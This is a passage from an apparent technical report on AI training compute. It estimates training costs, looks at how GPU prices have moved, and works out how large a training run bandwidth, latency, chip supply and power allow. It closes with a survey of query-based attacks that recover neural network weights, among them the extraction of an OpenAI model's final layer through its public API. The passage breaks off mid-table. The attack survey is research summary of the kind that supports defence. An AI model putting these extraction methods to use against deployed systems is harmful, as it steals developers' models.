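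In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) went further and called the 6 million dollar figure wrong. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars in total and that operating them cost another 944 million. These estimates depend on their belief that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Interconnects reports other estimates of the chip count as low as the equivalent of 20,000 A100s.

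Even if the larger number is right, most of that money can't be attributed to one model. Patel and colleagues themselves say that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and that the two companies used them for trading, research and answering queries as well as training. The training run used 2,048 H800s. If H800s cost as much as H100s, the cluster would cost about $124 million by the method used for Llama.

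Patel and colleagues also objected that the 5.6 million dollars left out the cost of owning the hardware. This objection is weaker, because market rent normally has to cover the owner's equipment, power and building. Their point about research is stronger. Repeating the run with DeepSeek's published method might cost close to 5.6 million dollars in rent, but developing the method cost a good deal more.

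### Price changes without hardware changes

A full-cost calculation for the Llama run counts parts and time, so it would give the same answer in any year, but the run's price would have changed within months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from 1.70 dollars in October 2025 to 2.35 dollars in March 2026. The run's 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost 52 million dollars at the lower price and 72 million at the higher one.

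Hardware prices don't all rise together, so an analyst can't reliably use money to compare two machines, even on the same day. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rental figures for 2026 from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which got them from the data company Ornn. By the autumn, rents had risen 35 per cent since January for the H100 and 160 per cent for the H200, which has more memory. An H200 had therefore become nearly twice as expensive relative to an H100. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, but other data also show large rises. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the hourly price of a newer Blackwell chip rose from 2.75 to 4.08 dollars in two months.

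Purchase prices have also risen. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that NVIDIA launched the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, at about 8,565 dollars in March 2025 and later listed it at 16,000. A shortage of memory chips was one cause. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for ordinary server memory were on track to reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers then raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had increased.

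Rental prices also depend on the terms of the contract. In the second quarter of 2024, renting an H100 on demand cost 3.90 dollars an hour, at least 50 percent more than on a one-year contract. The Llama run would have cost 120 million dollars at that price. Providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods and change them only when too many or too few of their chips are in use. Most rentals by value are longer, privately negotiated contracts, so published prices can differ somewhat from what large customers pay.

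Rising rents also undermine the depreciation method. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28 per cent of its value a year, which made sense while each new generation lowered the price of the last. But in early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. If a cluster's market value rose during a training run, the formula would give a negative hardware cost, even though the run had kept every chip occupied.

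The seller's profit also distorts the comparison. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's gross margin on a B200 at about 80 per cent of the selling price. The actual margin is probably lower, because NVIDIA sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, and its overall margin is about 73 per cent. Memory is nearly half of what a B200 costs to make but only 7 to 10 per cent of what a buyer pays for the chip. A breakdown of a data-centre owner's spending is therefore a poor guide to how much of the hardware is memory.

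An analyst could remove NVIDIA's profit by using manufacturing costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 server costs about 8,665 dollars per chip to make, while the buyer in the Llama example pays about 49,000. At that manufacturing cost and Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 a year, 3,520 chip-years come to about 7 million dollars, a tenth of the rental price. No source makes this calculation, but the result is closer to Wiener's count of components than any of the three prices for the run. It still includes the profits of NVIDIA's suppliers, and memory makers can charge NVIDIA more when memory is scarce.

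### A cheaper chip with as much arithmetic

In 2023, an A100 cost about 15,000 dollars. The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best card for video games, cost 1,599 dollars and had a slightly higher peak arithmetic rate in 8-bit formats. The A100's rate is for integers and the RTX 4090's is for floating-point numbers, so the comparison isn't exact and the ranking may not hold for 16-bit training.

| | A100 | RTX 4090 | A100 relative to RTX 4090 |
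|---|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 15,000 | 1,599 | 9.4 |
| Peak 8-bit rate, trillion operations per second | 624 | 661 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,040 GB/s | 1,080 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Link bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 9.4 |

The RTX 4090 provides about ten times as much arithmetic per dollar as the A100. Its memory is also cheaper, at 67 dollars per gigabyte compared with 188 for the A100. Only link bandwidth differs between the two chips in proportion to their price, at 25 dollars for each gigabyte per second on both. The H100, at about 24,000 dollars in 2023, cost 27 dollars for the same bandwidth.

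Slow links would make the cheaper chip a poor choice for a run like Meta's. In each step, every chip in the Llama run sent about 237 gigabytes of partial results to the others in its server. If the link figures count both directions, as they do for NVLink, an A100 could send that much in 0.8 seconds. An RTX 4090 would need 7.4 seconds, longer than Meta's entire training step. All the chip's arithmetic units and memory would be tied up while the data moved, so a run on the cheaper chips could have a higher full cost.

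Link speed closely matches the 13,400-dollar price difference, but most of that difference is probably profit rather than the cost of making fast links. Cottier and colleagues estimate that even the more advanced H100 costs only about 5,300 dollars to manufacture. The A100's 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would cost about 1,200 dollars at the price Epoch AI assumes for the B200. In 2023 NVIDIA had few serious competitors in AI chips, so it could charge far more for a chip that works well in a large cluster than for one that gamers buy one at a time.

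## How large a training run is feasible under each measure

The largest AI data centre of 2026 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a three-month training run, six times as many as the largest run with a published estimate. Counting operations alone gives no upper limit, because a developer can always add chips or time. Measures that include memory and the links between chips do show limits. Above roughly 10²⁸ operations, chips start to lose much of their time to moving data, and shortages of memory and packaging already restrict how many chips anyone can buy.

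### Chips, time and utilisation

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 13 times the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published enough to allow a comparable estimate, so the largest actual run is probably larger. The number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four- to sixfold). At that rate, the largest run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in mid-2026 and 1.3 × 10²⁸ in mid-2027.

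The size of data centres provides a separate estimate. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which assumes a three-month run in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, the top of the 15 to 35 per cent range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Operations in three months |
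|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1 × 10²⁸ |

The two estimates agree for 2026, but by January 2028 the fivefold trend would require 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly three times what Hyperion could do. The largest site's computing power has grown only 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Longer runs have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to training time, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

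The result also depends heavily on the kind of training. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of only 5 to 20 per cent, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. At that utilisation, Colossus 2 would perform between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

### Wiener's formula applied to the Llama run

No source applies Wiener's full-cost formula to AI training, so the following calculation is this report's own. The formula is

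$$F = \frac{T}{p}\left(p + m + (pr)^{3/2}\right)$$

An H100 contains a great many arithmetic units. At the rate Meta reports, one chip does the work of 400,000 simple processors that each perform one operation per nanosecond. Counted this way, the Llama run gives these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| T | Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| p | Processors | 6.6 × 10⁹ |
| m | Memory, in 16-bit numbers | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ |
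| r | Numbers exchanged with other chips, per operation | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The value of $r$ comes from the traffic between chips. In each step, a chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations and sends about 257 gigabytes to other chips, or about one 16-bit number for every 20,000 operations. Each chip's own memory counts as private, so reading it doesn't add to $r$.

Taken literally, the formula makes memory 100,000 times as expensive as processors, because the cluster can store 100,000 numbers per processor. But a circuit that does arithmetic takes up far more silicon than the storage for one number. Manufacturing costs are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that a B200's memory costs about three times as much as its logic dies, and this ratio stays the same however many chips the developer adds, since each comes with its own memory.

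The memory required for training grows more slowly than the number of chips. Suppose a developer wants 100 times as many operations in the same time and increases the model's size and the amount of training text by the same factor. The model becomes ten times as large, but the run needs 100 times as many chips. The 16 bytes per parameter would take up 0.04 gigabytes per chip, compared with 0.4 in the Llama run. Activations and extra copies of the parameters need more room, but the 16 bytes per parameter won't limit a larger dense model.

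The wiring term is 3 per cent of the processor term, with constant factors set to one. It would be about 80,000 times the processor term if every operation needed data from a random place in the cluster.

Even the 3 per cent figure assumes that chips send data to random places, which they don't. Wiener wrote the formula for processors that repeatedly access random locations in one large memory, and excluded the case where each processor works within its own memory. Training is much closer to the second case, because a chip reuses the data in its own memory many times. About 92 per cent of what a chip sends goes to the seven other chips in its server, and the rest follows a fixed schedule. Engineers can therefore place chips that exchange a lot of data close together, so the amount of wire can grow in proportion to the number of chips. This applies less well to mixture-of-experts models, which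 need all-to-all exchanges between chips.

The formula omits two problems that get worse as a run grows. It holds $r$ fixed, but $r$ rises when more chips split the same multiplication. It also uses a time of $T/p$ for any number of processors $p$, but training steps have to run one after another, so beyond some point extra processors are idle.

### Why each chip's share of the work shrinks

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much these two effects limit a run that must finish in three months. They simplified the language model to a stack of blocks, each with two large matrices, and left out attention and other smaller steps.

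A developer who wants 100 times as many operations in the same time needs 100 times as many chips. Each chip could keep the same amount of work per step if every training step became 100 times as large. The model grows tenfold, so the batch would have to grow tenfold too, which would waste much of the extra text.

The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but with diminishing returns. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that one step with a batch of $b$ tokens reduces the loss by

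$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from an unlimited batch and $b_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size gets half the maximum improvement. One four times as large gets 80 per cent, so the developer processes four times as much text for 1.6 times the improvement.

The critical batch size rises as the model improves, because detecting the remaining errors of a mostly correct model takes more text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows as the sixth root of the number of training operations. A run with 100 times as many operations could then use a batch only 2.2 times as large.

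Larger models also tend to have more layers, which the chips must process in order. In past models, depth grew almost as fast as this assumed batch size, so for their simplest estimates Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept both constant, at 4 million tokens and 100 blocks.

Under these assumptions, if the run is 100 times as large, each chip's matrix multiplications are a tenth as large. A matrix multiplication is like a box whose sides are the two dimensions of the matrix and the number of tokens. The number of operations is the volume of the box, and the data moved in and out is proportional to its surface area. Cutting the volume to a tenth cuts the surface area only to about 22 per cent, so each operation needs 2.2 times as much data.

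Splitting the model by layers makes the pieces even smaller, because the developer has to divide each copy's share of the batch into about 200 pieces to keep all 100 stages of the pipeline busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that very large runs work best when the developer increases every kind of parallelism together, because each kind divides the work along a different dimension.

### The bandwidth limit

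A server with eight H100s can perform $C$ = 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second and receive $B$ = 2 × 10¹¹ 16-bit numbers a second from the network. Suppose it holds a square piece of each matrix, $d$ numbers on a side, and processes $t$ tokens at a time. In a block's forward and backward passes, it performs $6d^2t$ multiply-and-adds and receives about $8dt$ numbers. The network keeps up only if

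$$\frac{6d^2t}{C} \ge \frac{8dt}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{4C}{3B} \approx 26{,}400$$

The server also has to process about 590 tokens at a time, or it will spend too long reading and updating data in its own memory.

These minimum sizes limit how many servers can usefully share a run. The formulas imply a largest model of about 13 trillion parameters, with 63 billion numbers in each matrix. Matrices of that size can occupy 90 servers per block, or 9,000 for all 100 blocks. A batch of 4 million tokens, split into pieces of 590 tokens, with 200 pieces per copy of the model, is enough for 34 copies. At 9,000 servers each, the copies would use about 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s. At full speed for three months, they would perform 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

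Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a fuller simulation that searches for the best way to divide each run. For dense models on H100s, it gave the same figure, 2 × 10²⁸, for the point where utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

Larger runs are possible past this point, but their full cost grows faster than their operation count. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the limit, utilisation typically falls as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Finishing the same run in half the time would therefore take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips instead of twice as many. The run would use 26 to 41 per cent more chip-hours for the same number of operations.

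### The latency limit

Latency limits the size of a training run no matter how many chips it uses. In a model with 100 blocks of two matrices each, every training step requires 200 matrix multiplications in the forward pass and at least 200 in the backward pass, one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that each takes at least 9 microseconds. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication on an A100, and the network adds a similar delay.

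A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given number of operations, the model would have 440 trillion parameters. By the $6ND$ rule, training it would take 2.3 × 10³¹ operations.

Training would use chips inefficiently well before that point. To keep a pipeline busy, each chip has to work through about 200 pieces of the batch and perform six multiplications on each, which takes three times as long as the shortest possible step. The developer could then train a model only a third as large on a third as many tokens, so the limit for efficient training is nine times lower, at about 3 × 10³⁰.

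Both limits vary with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch would quadruple the largest feasible run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simpler estimates accurate only to within one or two powers of ten.

### What would move the limits

The simulation shows how different hardware would change the size at which utilisation begins to fall. "Sparse" means a mixture-of-experts model.

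| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100s all connected at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Lower latency and faster links raise the limit much more together than separately. The A100 has a higher limit than the newer H100 because an H100 server does about three times as many operations a second as an A100 server but receives data over the network only twice as fast, so it needs larger pieces of work to stay busy.

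Larger batches could raise the limit even more. Researchers at DeepSeek reported that the best batch size grows with the number of training operations raised to a power of about 0.33, twice the exponent that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. With that exponent, the simulated limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more text than the 20-token rule recommends.

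*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from other researchers that falls between the two. Under this rule, the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of training tokens, or about the 0.24 power of operations. That growth rate would move the bandwidth limit to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations under the simpler formula. Such a run would use about 10¹⁵ tokens, thousands of times more than the longest run in that paper, so the extrapolation is very uncertain.

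Meta's choices for Llama also suggest that the baseline is too cautious. Meta trained a 126-layer model with batches of 16 million tokens and about 39 tokens of text per parameter. The larger batch raises the limits, although the extra text partly offsets this. With these figures, both formulas give limits about six times higher, at 1 × 10²⁹ for bandwidth and 1.3 × 10³² for latency.

### What newer hardware has changed

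Fast links can now join many more chips than the eight assumed. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips by NVLink, and Google joins up to 9,216 TPU v7 chips in one pod. In the bandwidth formula, the limit grows with the square of the computing power inside each fast-linked group, so going from 8 to 72 chips would raise it 81-fold, to about 1.6 × 10³⁰, if nothing else changed. Because the simulation also includes latency, it reached only 4 × 10²⁹ even with every H100 on NVLink, which makes that figure more believable for these racks.

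Faster chips, by contrast, can lower the limit. The B300's peak 16-bit arithmetic rate is 2.3 times the H100's, and if its network connection were no faster, the formula would put the limit about five times lower. Training in eight bits would raise the limit up to fourfold, because the chips calculate twice as fast and each number takes half as long to send. None of these changes reduces latency much, so the limit near 10³¹ still depends mainly on batch size and depth.

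Reinforcement learning adds a delay that the model doesn't cover. A language model has to write each answer token by token before learning from it. At 15 milliseconds per token, the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 25 minutes. If every update waited for a new set of such answers, three months would allow only about 5,000 updates. A developer can reduce the wait by updating the language model while other answers are still in progress, but it then learns partly from answers written by its older versions.

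Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's other simplifications mostly make large runs look easier. They assume that chips never fail, that experts always receive equal numbers of tokens, and that most communication happens during arithmetic. Gopalan and Ali point out that in real clusters, the same model and software can perform very differently depending on how the network distributes traffic.

### Memory and packaging limit the supply of chips

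A developer has to obtain millions of chips before any of these limits matter. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic output. Makers of phones, computers and network equipment took most of the remaining logic.

With the packaging and memory available, these companies could have made only about a tenth more AI chips. An estimate based on logic alone would suggest they could have made eight times as many by outbidding other buyers, which overstates the possible output about sevenfold. Epoch AI inferred chip numbers from company revenue and estimated how many chips fail in production, but errors in those figures are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

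The main bottleneck changed during the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies took nearly all of the packaging output of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC's monthly capacity then rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85 per cent.

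Memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using nearly all the HBM that manufacturers could make, even though American export controls had shut out most Chinese buyers. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers. Logic may become scarcer too, as NVIDIA's Rubin and other new chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process.

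Newer chips also have more memory relative to their computing power. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 12 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte of HBM, while a B300, with 288 gigabytes, has about 8 trillion. Using the H100's ratio to convert HBM supply into computing power would overestimate the computing power of B300s by nearly 60 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI chips will double annually.

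That share is still small. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. At 35 per cent utilisation, together they could perform 4 × 10²⁸ operations in three months, about 80 times the total for Grok 4. At current growth rates, a single training run would require around 10³¹ operations in six or seven years and need every AI chip in the world. The growth of training runs would have to slow before then, since the chips also have to answer queries and do other work. Epoch AI expects that once the leading developers use a much larger share of all chips, their growth will depend more directly on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to a trillion dollars a year.

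### Power and the size of a site

At 35 per cent utilisation, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need the equivalent of 7.4 million H100s, twice the computing power planned for Hyperion in January 2028. The New Carlisle site has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost 35 billion dollars. At the same power and cost per H100-equivalent, a site for this run would cost about 370 billion dollars and need about 12 gigawatts, enough to supply about 12 million American homes.

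Newer chips would reduce the power requirement. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* the record for power use has doubled every ten. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by about 40 per cent a year. Two more years at that rate would halve the requirement to about 6 gigawatts, which is still several times what New Carlisle uses.

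A developer could train across several sites with methods that exchange data less often, but would still need the same number of chips. Through early 2028, the supply of chips and power is therefore likely to limit dense pre-training runs before bandwidth or latency does.

### Where the measures agree

For dense models on well-connected clusters, operations and full cost give similar estimates of what is feasible, up to about 10²⁸ operations. Each chip comes with its own memory and links, so doubling the operations roughly doubles all the hardware in use or the time it runs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It measured utilisation on a single GPU and with models split across 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. While the GPUs were computing, utilisation stayed about the same as long as each one held the same amount of the model and processed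 the same amount of text at a time, but it changed considerably when either amount changed. The measurement excludes time spent waiting for other chips, so it shows only that the arithmetic itself scales well.

The operation count overstates how large a run is feasible when the work per chip shrinks, when generating answers takes up much of the run, or when a forecaster assumes that chip production can grow as fast as the supply of logic allows. It can also overstate what the extra operations achieve. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes training on a fixed pool of one billion tokens with different numbers of H100s and different deadlines, using the best batch size for each combination. Past a certain point, neither more chips nor more time reduced the model's error. The 13-trillion-parameter model at the bandwidth limit would need about 250 trillion tokens, 16 times as many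 as Meta used for Llama. A developer without that much text would have to repeat it, and might eventually use millions of chips without improving the model.

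## Recovering a model's weights by queries

Anyone who could work out a model's parameters from its answers would have the same model without the cost of training it. Researchers have done this for small, simple networks, producing copies whose outputs almost exactly match the original's on every input. But the largest network in the complete recoveries described below has about 100,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about four million times as many.

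Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated recovering a model's weights as cryptanalysis. The parameters correspond to a secret key, and the queries to messages that the attacker chooses and the target encrypts. Seen this way, a network is a weak cipher. Cipher designers make sure that changing one bit of the message scrambles the output, but network developers want accurate answers, and a small change to a network's input usually causes a small, regular change in its output.

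### Why bends reveal weights

The attacks work on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a ReLU. A network with one such layer and a single output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j c_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j) + d$$

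where $w_j$ is the list of neuron $j$'s weights, $b_j$ is its constant, $c_j$ is the weight that carries its result to the output, and $d$ is a final constant.

The output changes linearly with the input as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value. When neuron $j$ switches, the slope changes. The slopes along input $i$ before and after the switch differ by $c_j w_{ji}$, apart from the sign. Comparing these differences across inputs gives the neuron's weights relative to one another. Their overall scale doesn't matter, because a larger $w_j$ with a smaller $c_j$ gives the same network, but reversing their sign would make the neuron active where it should be zero.

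The number of queries depends on how many bends the attacker has to find and how many slopes to measure at each. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its effect, and then treats the second layer as the first. Errors build up from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. To prevent this, they developed a method that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers already recovered.

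### Attacks that see the raw output

Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of 100,480 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour. They used about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵. Stored as 64-bit numbers, the parameters amount to 6.4 million secret bits, compared with 128 for an AES-128 key, but a secret's size gives little protection if an attacker can learn it piece by piece.

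However, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker has generous access: they know the number and width of the layers, can submit any input, and see the full numerical output, which the network calculates in 64-bit arithmetic.

They also had trouble finding the neurons' signs. If the layers narrow enough from one to the next, the attacker can find each neuron's sign separately. Otherwise they had to try all $2^n$ combinations of signs for a layer of $n$ neurons, so their deeper networks had at most a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

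*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test for each neuron. A carefully chosen small change to the input affects one neuron much more than its neighbours. The network's output tends to change more on the side of the bend where that neuron is active, and a vote over 200 bends usually determines the sign. The time required grows as a fixed power of the network's size (polynomial time) instead of exponentially.

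The test network had 1.25 million parameters, with eight layers of 256 neurons, and sorted small photographs into ten classes. Trying every combination of signs would have taken $2^{256}$ attempts per layer. The new method found all the signs in 32 minutes on 256 processor cores, or about 137 core-hours. At three queries per bend, the vote takes about 154,000 queries per layer, plus some extra checks because of limited precision. The experiment recovered only the signs, so it doesn't show how long recovering the whole network would take.

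Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* that other researchers found that the test commonly gets some signs wrong and that using more bends often doesn't help. Wrong signs ruin the recovery of later layers. The attacker can correct a few by trying combinations, but if there are many, the attack again takes exponential time. Chen and colleagues also found that recovering weights from changes in slope fails when layers widen sharply. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had no trouble finding signs in layers twice as wide as the input.

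The attacker doesn't always need to know the layers' widths. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, start by guessing that a layer has one neuron and run part of the attack. They then raise the guess by one neuron at a time until patterns in the results show that it is right. Their attack still needs the raw output, but the number of partial runs grows only in proportion to the layer's width, so hiding the architecture of a small ReLU network gives little protection.

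### Attacks that see only the chosen label

Many interfaces return only the chosen answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers behind the early attacks considered this a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that an attacker can recover the weights from labels alone, but at an exponential cost. For a network with $d_0$ inputs, $n$ neurons and $k$ hidden layers, the attack takes about

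$$d_0 \times 2^n \times \log_2(1/\epsilon) \text{ queries} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \times 2^{\,n^2+n+k} \text{ steps of computation}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the precision the attacker wants.

In their experiments, recovering networks of up to 100,000 parameters took at most several hours on a single core. The formula suggests that recovery this fast is possible only with very few neurons. For example, a network with 50,000 inputs and two neurons has about 100,000 parameters, but $2^n$ is only 4. The formula gives more than $2^{137}$ queries for the digit network that Carlini and colleagues recovered, which has 784 inputs and 128 neurons.

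*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini and others, reduced the time needed for extraction to polynomial. The attacker can't see the output's slope but can trace the boundary between inputs that get different labels. This boundary also bends where a neuron switches. Several bends from the same neuron reveal its weights, up to sign, but the attacker first has to work out which bends come from the same neuron. The demonstration used information from inside the network, and its reported time excluded the step of grouping the bends.

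In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to group 2,000 bends from 847 hours to about a minute. They then attacked a network with four layers of 64 neurons without any inside information, and recovered weights up to the sign. The last column below gives their query counts divided by the number of weights recovered.

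| Layer | Neurons recovered | Queries | Hours | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 440,000 |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 2.9 million |

The number of queries per weight rises nearly 600-fold in two layers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) gives a reason why depth can increase the number so much. Some neurons in trained networks are almost always active, and in deeper layers it can take exponentially many queries to find an input that switches one off. The attacker can't recover a neuron's weights directly without finding the bend in its output where it switches on or off, and ignoring the neuron introduces errors into later layers. Ito and colleagues concluded that the attack isn't always polynomial.

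They also proposed working around the problem by inferring the effect of such a neuron from bends in the next layer. The result may not match the original weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays active. This is nearly as good for an attacker who wants a working copy, because inputs on which the copy and the original differ are extremely rare.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the same researchers carried out every step using labels alone. They targeted trained image classifiers with four or six layers of 16 neurons. The larger ones have about 14,000 parameters if they take all 784 pixels of a standard digit image. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random test inputs, but this doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

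Agreement on labels also doesn't prove that an attacker has found the right weights. Very different parameters can produce the same labels on a test set, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extraction meets Distillation*. They used inside information to recover part of each network and trained the rest on labels. Their copies agreed with two small artificial networks on at least 98.9 per cent of test inputs, but with two photograph classifiers on only 56 and 58 per cent.

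The table summarises the main results.

| Attack | Target | Access | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 100,480 parameters | Raw output | 3 million | Under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 1.25 million parameters, signs only | Raw output | About 600 per neuron for most layers | 32 minutes on 256 cores |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 100,000 parameters | Labels | Grow as 2ⁿ | Several hours on one core |
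| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Two convolutional layers of an image network, about 2,550 weights | Labels | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 layers of 16 neurons | Labels | – | – |

### One layer of a production language model

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication with no ReLU. In Llama 3.1 405B, it turns an internal list of 16,384 numbers into a score for each of 128,000 tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 16,384 independent directions, whatever the prompts. Someone who collects enough of these lists can count the directions to find the length of the internal list. They can also recover the matrix from the same data, up to a change of coordinates.

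In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's public interface for under 20 dollars. They found that the models' hidden dimensions, the lengths of their internal lists of numbers, were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries.

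The researchers did not recover any earlier layer, so they couldn't run a copy of any of these models. The last layer has only about half a per cent of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B. The attack was cheap because the last layer is linear, and the same method can't simply be extended to earlier layers. The attack also needed an interface that returned probabilities and let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

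### The full cost of a larger attack

None of these papers gives the full cost of an attack, so the following calculation is this report's own. It starts from the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, which needed about 300,000 bends for the second layer of a 64-neuron network. It then scales the attack up to a hypothetical ReLU network with Llama's depth and internal width (126 layers of 16,384 neurons), which would have 34 billion parameters.

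The calculation assumes that the number of bends is proportional to the number of neurons, and that the number of queries per bend is proportional to the width. For each bend, the attacker stores its position and two directions as 64-bit numbers. The new method groups $n$ bends in a layer of width $d$ in at most about $nd^3 + n^2d$ operations.

| For one layer | Width 64 | Width 16,384 |
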